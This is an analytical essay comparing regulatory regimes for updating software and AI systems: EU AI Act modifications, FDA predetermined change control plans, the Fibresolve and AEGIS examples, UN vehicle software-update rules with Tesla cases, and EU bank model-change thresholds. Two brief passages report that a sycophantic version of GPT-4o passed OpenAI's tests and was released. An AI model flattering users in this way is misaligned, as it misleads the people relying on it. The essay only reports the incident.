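A narrow reading can miss a large change that builds up through many small ones. Six updates might each lower the pass rate of applicants with career breaks by one percentage point, and none would look substantial. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to the burden. Drug factories would face a comparable check under the PIC/S draft. For a hiring tool, the check could be as simple as comparing the current version with the one in the last full assessment,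 instead of with last month's.

An update to one system can also affect another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets looser alarm thresholds for patients the first rates as low-risk. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but shifts its ratings, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The update may not count as a substantial modification of either system. Monitoring under Article 72 might detect the problem, since it includes interactions between systems, but the two providers would have to share their data.

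Many tools may stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Under Article 111, a hiring tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as essentially the same as a substantial modification. The maker of an older tool therefore has even more reason to call its updates minor, because one substantial update would trigger all the duties at once. Until the rules apply, the Act does not require the maker to keep the technical documentation that could show an update was substantial.

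## Medical devices: updates approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can plan updates ahead, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first approve the plan. The company may then release the planned updates without further approval, provided each one passes the tests the company promised to run. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the maker of a hiring tool can plan its updates without anyone's approval.

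Without a plan approved in advance, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness usually needs a new submission to the FDA. Manufacturers make many of these changes. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) count 53,315 supplements for the 1,678 devices of all kinds approved through the FDA's strictest route, or about 32 per device.

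Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that they are optional. A company can ask for one through any of the three main routes to market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 1,450 authorised AI devices used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest.

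### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding. It keeps the three-part plan from the December 2024 edition, which is the source of the details given here. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August edition also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission.

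The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The company states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will apply the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the company can test. Typical changes are retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting scans from another make of machine, and improving results for a group of patients who previously had little data.

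The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company sets the pass marks in advance and links every change on the list to its own tests. If a version fails, the company records the failure and does not release that version, but it may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. An auditor should ask to see every retest, since a company that keeps retesting could eventually pass by luck.

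The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all the changes together. Assessing the combined effect would have been useful to OpenAI in April 2025, when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial.

The plan has a title and a version number, and the FDA cites both in its authorisation letter, so an outsider can tell which plan applied on a given date. The company records each update and its approval in its own quality system. Under the rules in force when the FDA wrote the 2024 text, the company had to keep these records for the expected life of the device, but no less than two years after release.

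The label should tell users that the device has a plan and, after an update, describe what changed, which data the company used and how well the device now performs. It should not mention planned changes that the company has not yet made. The FDA also recommends that public summaries list the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, but leave out trade secrets.

An appendix lists suggested questions for companies to consider, including whether the version number will appear when a doctor reviews a result and whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version. Another is whether the company will rerun past patients' data through the new model and tell those patients if the result differs in a clinically important way. The equivalent for a hiring tool would be to rerun the applications it had rejected.

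The FDA's review is mostly of the plan, because it does not see the test results before an update goes out. The company produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, judges it against the agreed pass marks and keeps it on file. If the company later files a new submission for another reason, it summarises its updates, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

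### What still needs a new submission

A company with a plan has to check two things before each update: that the change is on the list, and that it followed the protocol and met the pass marks. If either is untrue, the ordinary rules apply, and it will probably need a new submission. The FDA illustrates this with invented devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
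| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within a set margin | The company wants to claim that the monitor predicts instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
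| Feeding-tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The change itself was on the list, and the company may have had a good reason to change the standard for a correct answer. But if a company can change that standard after seeing the data, it can pick one that its model meets.

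Deviating from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court order. Changing the plan also usually requires a new submission.

### Fibresolve: an update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), lung scarring with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 related diseases, and when the scan is inconclusive they may have to order a surgical biopsy, which is risky. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change control plan.

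*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If this information is missing, the software uses version 1.

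The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had IPF. The patients formed a "locked" cohort, a fixed set of cases that the developers had kept out of training. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
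|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

IMVARIA's plan used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a set margin, in this case 10 points. The low ends of the two intervals were −1.2 and −0.5, both far above −10, so version 2 passed.

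The result does not show that version 2 is better, because both intervals include zero. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the numbers imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. In patients with well-preserved lung capacity, both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the extra information did not help with mild disease.

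A margin of 10 points seems generous to me for a tool that finds fewer than half the cases.

The margin amounts to about eight of the 83 patients. A new version whose sensitivity was 4 percentage points lower would also have passed if its confidence interval had the same width. IMVARIA tied the margin to the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which ran from 31.0% to 51.7%. A smaller original study would have had a wider interval, so this method would have justified a looser margin. As a second safeguard, the plan required version 2 to meet the original study's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%.

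At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA. The authors offer the two versions' outputs on reasonable request, so an outsider could check the statistics, but could not rerun the software because the details of the model and its training are proprietary.

The study that supported version 1's authorisation used the same 300 patients, which the authors list as a limitation. Reusing them makes the comparison more precise and saves the cost of a new study, but each reuse increases the risk that a model will appear better by chance. If a company tried 20 equally good candidates on these patients and kept the best scorer, that candidate would look like an improvement through luck alone. Nothing suggests that IMVARIA did this, and the paper describes a single planned change. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent the problem, and an audit trail could help by recording every time anyone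 scored a model on the locked cohort.

The cases are also old, drawn from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so the test cannot show how version 2 performs on today's patients and scanners.

### Small losses that add up

If a company compares each update only with the version before it, small losses can pass one at a time and add up to a large one. Suppose each of five updates lowers a device's true sensitivity by 3 points. Each loss is well within a 10-point margin, so all five updates can pass, leaving the device's sensitivity 15 points below that of the version the FDA authorised. A series of small edits can similarly avoid being classed as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

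*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem, known as "bio-creep", a term from testing new drugs. In the paper's simulations, simple approval rules of the kind a regulator might consider often let performance decline. The paper proposes two stricter policies, one that controls the expected number of bad approvals over time and another that controls error ratios.

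Real tests are noisy, so whether an update passes depends partly on chance. The table shows the probability of passing for a hypothetical device that starts at 90% sensitivity. It assumes a 10-point margin, new patients for each test, and about the same precision as Fibresolve's sensitivity comparison.

| Update | True sensitivity | Loss since last version | Chance of passing | Loss since original | Chance of passing |
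|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 3 points | 85% | 3 points | 85% |
| 2 | 84% | 3 points | 85% | 6 points | 45% |
| 3 | 81% | 3 points | 85% | 9 points | 10% |
| 4 | 78% | 3 points | 85% | 12 points | 1% |
| 5 | 75% | 3 points | 85% | 15 points | Under 0.1% |

If the company compares each version only with the previous one, all five updates pass about 43% of the time. If it compares each version with the original, the third update will probably fail. A loss of 3 or 6 points can still go undetected, so this comparison limits the total loss but does not prevent it.

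Comparing an update with the last version is still useful because a comparison with the original can miss a large drop. If one update gains 8 points and the next loses 9, the device is only 1 point below the original and will probably pass that comparison, even though it is 9 points worse than the version its users had before. The FDA recommends both comparisons.

The comparison requires the original software, but it can use new patients. Running the old and new versions side by side on this year's patients would avoid both the ageing data and the repeated use of one test set, but it would require collecting and diagnosing new cases.

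The law applies a similar rule to competitors. A company that uses the 510(k) route to show that its device is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare its own with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission, companies can use that version for the comparison instead. Performance could therefore decline gradually from one clearance to the next, though the FDA would review each step.

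### Why so few devices have a plan

Few companies have asked for a plan so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, which found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan.

Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public could learn about those plans. They found a list of modifications for 90%, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for 72%. The missing parts may exist in the confidential files, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device cannot read them. Among the plans with a notification scheme, only 30% relied on writing to users directly, while 70% relied on labels or instructions for use, which a doctor who has used the device for a year may not reread.

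The timing explains some of the low uptake. The first of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023, and the final guidance came out only in December 2024. Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, so if the two counts are comparable, most of the 43 came in 2025.

Manufacturers can use a shorter procedure, the Special 510(k), for some changes to their own devices. According to FDA Law Blog's *Small change FDA's final predetermined change control plan PCCP guidance ditches ML* (2025), they can use it to modify an existing predetermined change control plan but not to set up a first one. A company that wants to add a plan to a device already on sale therefore has to go through a fuller review.

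A plan is also risky for the company, which has to predict its updates, design tests for all of them and persuade the FDA, perhaps years before it knows which ones it will want. If the FDA is not satisfied with the plan, it may withhold authorisation of the device until the company withdraws the plan. A company that expects one large update in three years may find it easier to file a new submission then, and small changes need no submission anyway.

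Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and write that unidentified barriers remain, since companies with different levels of experience had managed to get plans. It is hard to judge how much has been missed, because their figures count plans, not updates. They don't show how many of the other 751 devices would have changed with a plan, or how many of the 43 companies have used theirs.

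### The proposed EU reform

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act already contains an exception for planned changes. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, assess the proposal as it stood in August 2026. One of them works at Philips, which makes medical devices.

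At present, an update may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment. Freyer and colleagues write that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a model that stays fixed while patients and clinical practice change. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would submit its planned changes with its application and could then make them without a new authorisation.

They welcome this but expect it to have limited effect, because a plan covers only the changes a company can foresee. It would not suit a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new cases, or an AI agent that looks up medical papers in a database that other people update. They also say American manufacturers' experience suggests that a plan gives only as much freedom as the regulator will accept. They want the Commission to define which software changes outside a plan should trigger a reassessment.

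Their objection about continuous learning is partly an objection to approving any update in advance, because nobody can test a version that does not exist yet. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that companies limit how much these can change the software, but the wider those limits are, the less a patient can learn from the approval about the software in use.

Another part of the proposal would reduce outside review. Hospitals may already build and use their own devices without the usual conformity assessment if no equivalent product is on the market. The proposal would let them continue for ten years after an equivalent appeared and, in some circumstances, pass their devices to other hospitals. Freyer and colleagues warn that AI tools could then stay in routine use for long periods without oversight by a notified body. Updates to those tools might also receive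 no review from outside the hospital.

The proposal is still under negotiation. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices where device law protects patients equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

### AEGIS: judging the new version and the old one

A change control plan mainly governs whether a new version may be released. Someone also has to notice when the version already in use stops working well. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki et al., 2026) cites a review of 943 adverse event reports on 823 AI devices, which found the FDA's reporting system insufficient for judging their safety. A gradual decline in accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it. Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release, according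 to the Congressional Research Service.

AEGIS is a software framework that a manufacturer could use to make these decisions by fixed rules. Each time new data arrive, it retrains the model, tests the result on a fixed set of patients and checks the following in order:

1. If sensitivity is below a safety floor, it rejects the new version.
2. If performance is below a slightly higher threshold, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference, it sends the version to clinicians for review.
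3. If the new data differ moderately from the old, it approves the version with conditions.
4. Otherwise, it approves the version.

It can also raise an alarm about the version already in use. The reference stays fixed across updates, which helps guard against bio-creep.

The researchers used public hospital records to test AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set had 4,067 patients. The first six rounds used ordinary data from one hospital, and the researchers designed the other five to trigger particular decisions.

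| Round | New data | Sensitivity of new version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary records from one hospital | 72.3% to 75.3% | Approve |
| 6 | Records from another hospital | 80.9% | Approve with conditions |
| 7 | Clean records, with contamination in the training data | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | Approve; alarm about the version in use |
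| 9 | Clean records | 82.4% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Reject; alarm about the version in use |

Round 10 shows why the alarm is separate. When an update is rejected, the hospital normally keeps the old version, but here the old version was failing too, and somebody had to decide whether to switch it off.

The round 8 approval is puzzling. AEGIS sent the round 7 version for review because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the reference of 72.3%, more than the permitted 1.5. AEGIS then approved the round 8 version, which was 2.6 points below the same reference. A reviewer with the decision log would want to find out whether the rules contain a further condition or something went wrong.

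The model approved in round 9 had a sensitivity about 10 points higher than in round 0, but its specificity had fallen from 93.3% to 85.6%, so false alarms among patients without sepsis had more than doubled. That may be a good trade for sepsis, where a missed case can be fatal, but staff who get too many alarms may start to ignore them. AEGIS approved it because the review threshold for specificity was only 60%. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their thresholds as illustrative and write that a real product would need a proper hazard analysis to set them.

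The AEGIS paper acknowledges that deliberately provoking a decision shows only that the rules work as written. It also reports a test on brain-tumour scans, where the differences between groups of images were real, and a separate test of whether AEGIS could tell one hospital's patients from another's. With batches of 500 patients, AEGIS detected the change of hospital every time and raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. It missed some changes with smaller batches, so a small hospital might wait a long time for a warning.

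This test detects changes in patients' measurements, such as temperature or blood results. It would miss a change in what those measurements predict, for example if a new treatment changed which patients later develop sepsis but not their readings on admission. A hospital has to wait for the final diagnoses and compare them with the model's predictions to detect that kind of change.

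## Vehicle software: certified update processes and recalls

In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a carmaker needs a certificate for its software update process before an authority will approve a new model. It can then release many updates without further approval, including some it had not foreseen when it applied. The FDA's change control plans, by contrast, cover only specific changes agreed in advance. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts afterwards if it finds a safety defect.

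The certificate comes from UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021. The regulation matters for AI because the EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law.

### The certificate

Under the text published by the UN (2021), a national approval authority assesses the maker's "software update management system", meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, and the maker must pass another assessment to renew it. The authority can check the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate if the procedures no longer meet the requirements.

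The authority also tests a vehicle of that model to check whether the maker does what its documents describe. *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), from the UK's vehicle approval agency, VCA, calls the regulation "audit based" and explains that the agency interviews the people involved as well as assessing the system. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new approvals of whole car models since July 2024. Since July 2026, it has also covered every new car whose maker sends out updates that affect approved characteristics.

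The UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), a notice to member countries, made amendments to Regulation No. 156 binding from 4 June 2026. The details here come from the original text.

### One update, from the engineers to the car

Suppose a car can steer itself and keep its distance on motorways while the driver watches the road. A camera films the driver's face, and a trained model decides whether the driver is looking away. People who wear sunglasses complain of false warnings, so engineers retrain the model on more pictures of drivers in sunglasses. Under Regulation No. 156, the update would go through roughly these steps:

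1. The maker gives the new version a unique identifier. It records the approved system's hardware and software before and after the update, including data such as hashes of the files.
2. It records the purpose of the update, the systems the update may affect and which of those have official approval. It also has to look for connections between systems. If an emergency-stop function uses the same camera, the new model affects that function too.
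3. It decides whether the update affects any approval, and records whether it asked the authority.
4. It confirms that the update has passed its tests. It then lists the cars that will receive the update and checks that their last known hardware and software are compatible.
5. It tells drivers what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take. If a wireless installation fails, the car must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state. Afterwards the driver can find out whether the installation worked.

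The third step is the hardest. For approvals under Regulation No. 156, the maker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance or the documents behind its approval. The authority then accepts that the existing approval still holds or asks for a new test report. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems like this one, has its own section on modifications.

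| Change to the camera software | Does the maker have to ask? |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a warning message | Probably not, but it still records the update |
| Retrain the model on drivers in sunglasses | Yes, if the change affects performance or the approval tests no longer describe the car |
| Let drivers take their hands off the wheel for the first time | Yes, because this adds a function the authority never approved |

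The retrained model might produce fewer false warnings but miss some drivers who are looking at their phones. A maker that tested it only on people in sunglasses could honestly record that it had found no effect on the approval. The maker of the hiring tool could do the same after testing its February instruction.

The required record is still better than the one the AI Act mandates for a hiring tool, because it includes the purpose of every update and whether the maker sought approval. An auditor can therefore list every update the maker decided not to report. But the record does not have to name the person who made that decision, and the maker keeps it on its own premises. The regulation requires secure storage but not a tamper-evident log.

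The rule about returning to the old version covers only updates that fail or stop halfway. It doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car worse at detecting distracted drivers.

### The number that ties the car to its approval

Each approved system can carry an identification number called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the UN regulation that covers the system. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists RX79SWIN for steering, which falls under Regulation No. 79. The driver-assistance system in the example would have an RX171SWIN.

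An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and look it up in a register the maker has to keep. For each number, the register lists the relevant software versions and their hashes, before and after every update. If a car shows the old number months after the maker supposedly updated it, the inspector knows something went wrong.

The number changes only if an update leads to a new or extended approval. If nobody asked the authority about the sunglasses update, or the authority accepted it under the existing approval, a car running the old model and a car running the new one would show the same number. After a crash, an investigator would therefore also need the exact software version.

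Regulators are still working out how to apply software identification numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes a plan to add software identification and update rules to many separate regulations, including those on steering and driver assistance. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles postponed the revised text to its next session.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

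Authorities can supervise a driver-assistance system much more closely than the certificate alone would require. In spring 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, which does most of the driving while the driver watches. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that took more than 18 months and used over 1,000 of RDW's own test runs, as well as data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

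Tesla must check any significant update to its self-driving software with the Dutch regulator, RDW, beforehand, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). RDW has already approved at least one set of changes, under which the system becomes Tesla Assisted Driving. For the time being, RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

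RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the approved system "without any relevant incidents", but did not define a relevant incident. Even if the count is right, zero events over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 8 million kilometres (at 95% confidence). Fatal crashes are much rarer than that in ordinary driving, so the figure cannot show whether the system makes them more or less common. A significant update would weaken the evidence further.

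Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European road safety group ETSC asked RDW how it monitors the system's safety on the road and whether the monitoring and reporting rules in Regulation No. 171 apply. RDW says it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

### The Autopilot recall

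No American authority approves a car or its updates before release, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards, sometimes very quickly. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day into the process and data behind Tesla's certification. The audit covers, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some federal standards did not apply to the car.

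Tesla's Autopilot had been on the road for years before its largest recall. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA was investigating whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. Tesla acknowledged in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

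The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla's remedy was a remote software update. The update made the visual warnings more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on where and how drivers used Autosteer, and suspended access for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the remedy by January 2026. A recall that requires a visit to a garage would be unlikely to reach that rate. But the figure measures only whether the update was installed, and NHTSA soon had doubts about whether it worked.

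In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation, concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings had in some circumstances been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. It also opened a new inquiry into the remedy, citing its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that had already received the update. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it, so a car could count as "remedied" while that part was switched off.

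Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but were not part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. These updates make the recall remedy harder to judge, because a fall in crashes might be due to them instead. To separate the effects, an investigator would need to know which updates each car had, when they arrived, which settings the driver chose, and how far the car had driven on Autopilot before and after each update.

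NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. Tesla could keep updating the cars during that time, so any conclusion may concern software that few of them still run.

The American system is at least easier for outsiders to examine, because the agency publishes much of its paperwork. Anyone can read the description of the defect, the number of cars updated each quarter and the reasons for the new inquiry. Dutch drivers have no comparable public record of the changes RDW approved.

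### New rules for driverless cars

The UN has extended the idea of auditing a maker's procedures from updates to driverless cars as a whole. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which can do all the driving without a person watching. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The other text, a "global technical regulation", also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Each country must put it into national law.

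UN regulations take effect only after member countries have had six months to object, so Regulation No. 185 could not come into force before late December 2026.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the global text requires of makers:

- a safety management system, meaning procedures for keeping the vehicle safe throughout its life
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system can do all the driving safely
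- monitoring and reporting after release

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the new framework as built around the safety case and the safety management system. Auditors examine the management system to judge whether the manufacturer can find and control risks, and the safety case to judge whether it has done so for a particular vehicle. Auditing update procedures alone would let them judge the manufacturer's ability to manage risks, but not whether it had controlled them in that vehicle.

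The monitoring is meant to reveal problems that both reviews missed. Makers must track how their vehicles perform on the road and report safety problems to the authorities. According to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a summary from a European transport technology partnership, these duties and the required data recorders should give public bodies much better access to data. The data will be most useful for assessing updates if each report includes the software version.

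The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### What an audit of the process can miss

The main argument for certifying the process is speed. RDW spent more than 18 months on FSD Supervised and issues around 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their parts. If every software change needed its own approval, a maker that found a dangerous bug would have to wait in a very long queue. With a certified process, one review covers hundreds of updates, and the maker can release an urgent repair as soon as it finishes its own tests, provided the repair doesn't affect an approval.

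A company with a sound update process can still release a bad update, as OpenAI did when the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed its normal tests and approvals. Regulation No. 156 requires a record confirming that an update passed its tests, but that confirmation is only as reassuring as the tests. The Autopilot recall concerned a design that let drivers stop paying attention, and a manufacturer can build such a design while keeping flawless records. Someone also has to set requirements for the car itself, as Regulation No. 171 does for driver assistance.

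The other weakness is that the maker decides which updates to report. Regulation No. 156 addresses this by requiring the authority to review the maker's decisions periodically, especially decisions not to notify the authority. It may do this by checking a sample.

What an authority finds by sampling updates depends on how it chooses the sample. Suppose a maker released 50 updates in three years without notifying the authority, and should have reported two of them. If the authority picks ten at random, its chance of finding at least one of the two is 36%. But if both are among 12 updates that affected driver assistance, and the authority picks its ten from those 12, the chance rises to 98%.

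This check works only if the maker has correctly recorded which systems each update affects. An update wrongly listed as affecting only the radio would never be among the 12, so the authority should also check a few of the other updates. The AI Act has no equivalent check for hiring tools, although an authority could ask a company for all the updates it had judged not to be substantial and test ten of them.

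The reviewer also needs to know about both the process and the car, but different authorities may be responsible for each. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a German complaint about a case in which one country's authority had certified the maker's process and another's had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Germany proposed that the same authority should do both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, because the certificate covers the whole company, and suggested that the authorities share information instead. The two countries joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a new proposal in May 2026, and the UN group responsible was still reviewing the question in September.

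## Bank risk models: changes sorted by their measured effect

A bank in the EU that uses its own models to set its capital has to report every change to those models, whereas a carmaker under Regulation No. 156 decides which updates to report. The measured effect of a change helps determine whether the bank reports it afterwards, gives notice beforehand or asks for permission.

Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a supervisor lets a bank estimate that risk with its own models, which predict how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. These predictions determine each loan's risk weight. If a €200,000 mortgage has a weight of 20%, it counts as €40,000, and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of that, the basic minimum, which is €3,200. A model that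 produces lower weights saves the bank money, whether or not it is more accurate.

### Three classes of change

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to risk models by their type and by how much they reduce the risk-weighted total of a bank's loans. If the two tests put a change in different classes, the higher class applies.

| Class | What the bank must do | Fall that triggers it | Examples that qualify at any size |
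|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Get permission | 1.5% of the whole bank's total, or 15% of the part the model covers | A new definition of default; a new modelling approach for grading borrowers |
| Prior notice | Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead | 5% of the part the model covers | A new data source for grading borrowers |
| Later notice | Report afterwards, at least once a year | None | Adding the latest year of data |

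Only falls count towards the thresholds, because the rule is meant to stop banks holding too little capital. The bank has to compare the old and new models on the same loans at the same date, so that growth in lending cannot mask a fall. If the bank is unsure which class a change belongs to, it must choose the higher one.

Even for the smallest change, the bank sends the supervisor a description, the reason, the date, the loans affected, confirmation of internal approval and, where applicable, the measured effect. An application for permission also includes technical documents, an independent validation report, and the current and previous version numbers.

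The rule requires much of the minimum record proposed earlier for a hiring tool, but not a way to reverse the change or a tamper-evident log. The supervisor's copy of what the bank submitted would still expose any later rewriting.

### A change that crosses the line

Suppose a bank has a risk-weighted total of €100 billion. Its mortgage model covers €20 billion of that, and its small-business model covers €4 billion.

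| | Mortgage model | Small-business model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Fall of €1 billion (5% of the model's part) | Fall of €0.2 billion (5% of the model's part) |
| Permission | Fall of €1.5 billion (1.5% of the bank) | Fall of €0.6 billion (15% of the model's part) |

For any model that covers more than a tenth of the bank's total, the 1.5% threshold comes first.

The bank adds the latest year of data to its mortgage model. Few borrowers defaulted that year, so the model's part of the total falls from €20 billion to €18.4 billion. The bank would normally only have to report this type of change afterwards. But the €1.6 billion fall is 1.6% of the bank's total, which is large enough to require permission. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, the change would free about €128 million of capital.

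The bank could try to avoid this by updating the model for flats in March and for houses in June. The first step might lower the total by €0.9 billion, or 4.5% of the model's part, and the second by €0.7 billion, or 3.7% of what remained. Neither step reaches any threshold. But under Article 3(3), a bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, so it has to count the two steps together.

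### Amendments and a faster route to approval

The thresholds have not changed since 2014. A 2015 amendment extended the regulation to models of market risk, the risk of losses from price movements. A separate rule published in October 2025 covers the newest market-risk models, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on RTS for materiality assessment for alternative internal model changes* (2025).

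The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for banks, sent a larger revision to the Commission on 30 March 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) keeps the existing thresholds for model changes but shortens the list of types of change that always need permission. Banks had complained that some approvals took several years, and the EBA agreed that the volume of requests left supervisors too little time to investigate problems on their own initiative.

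The EBA considered relying on the thresholds alone but estimated that about 70% of material changes would then no longer count as material. So most of the changes that needed permission had qualified by type, not by measured effect. The EBA rejected the idea partly because a redesigned model can give similar totals today and very different ones in a recession.

Several details of the draft would suit other AI systems. Under the draft, recalculating a model counts as a change even when only the data are new, a point the 2014 text left open to argument. Banks would have to give notice before removing certain validation tests or lowering their pass marks, but could give notice of stricter tests afterwards. A similar rule for AI providers would reveal when a company had made its own safety tests easier to pass.

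Under the draft, a bank would also give a fuller reason for each change, including whether it fixes a known fault. But the draft's list of documents leaves out the implementation date and the version numbers, so an investigator would have to get both from the bank's own records.

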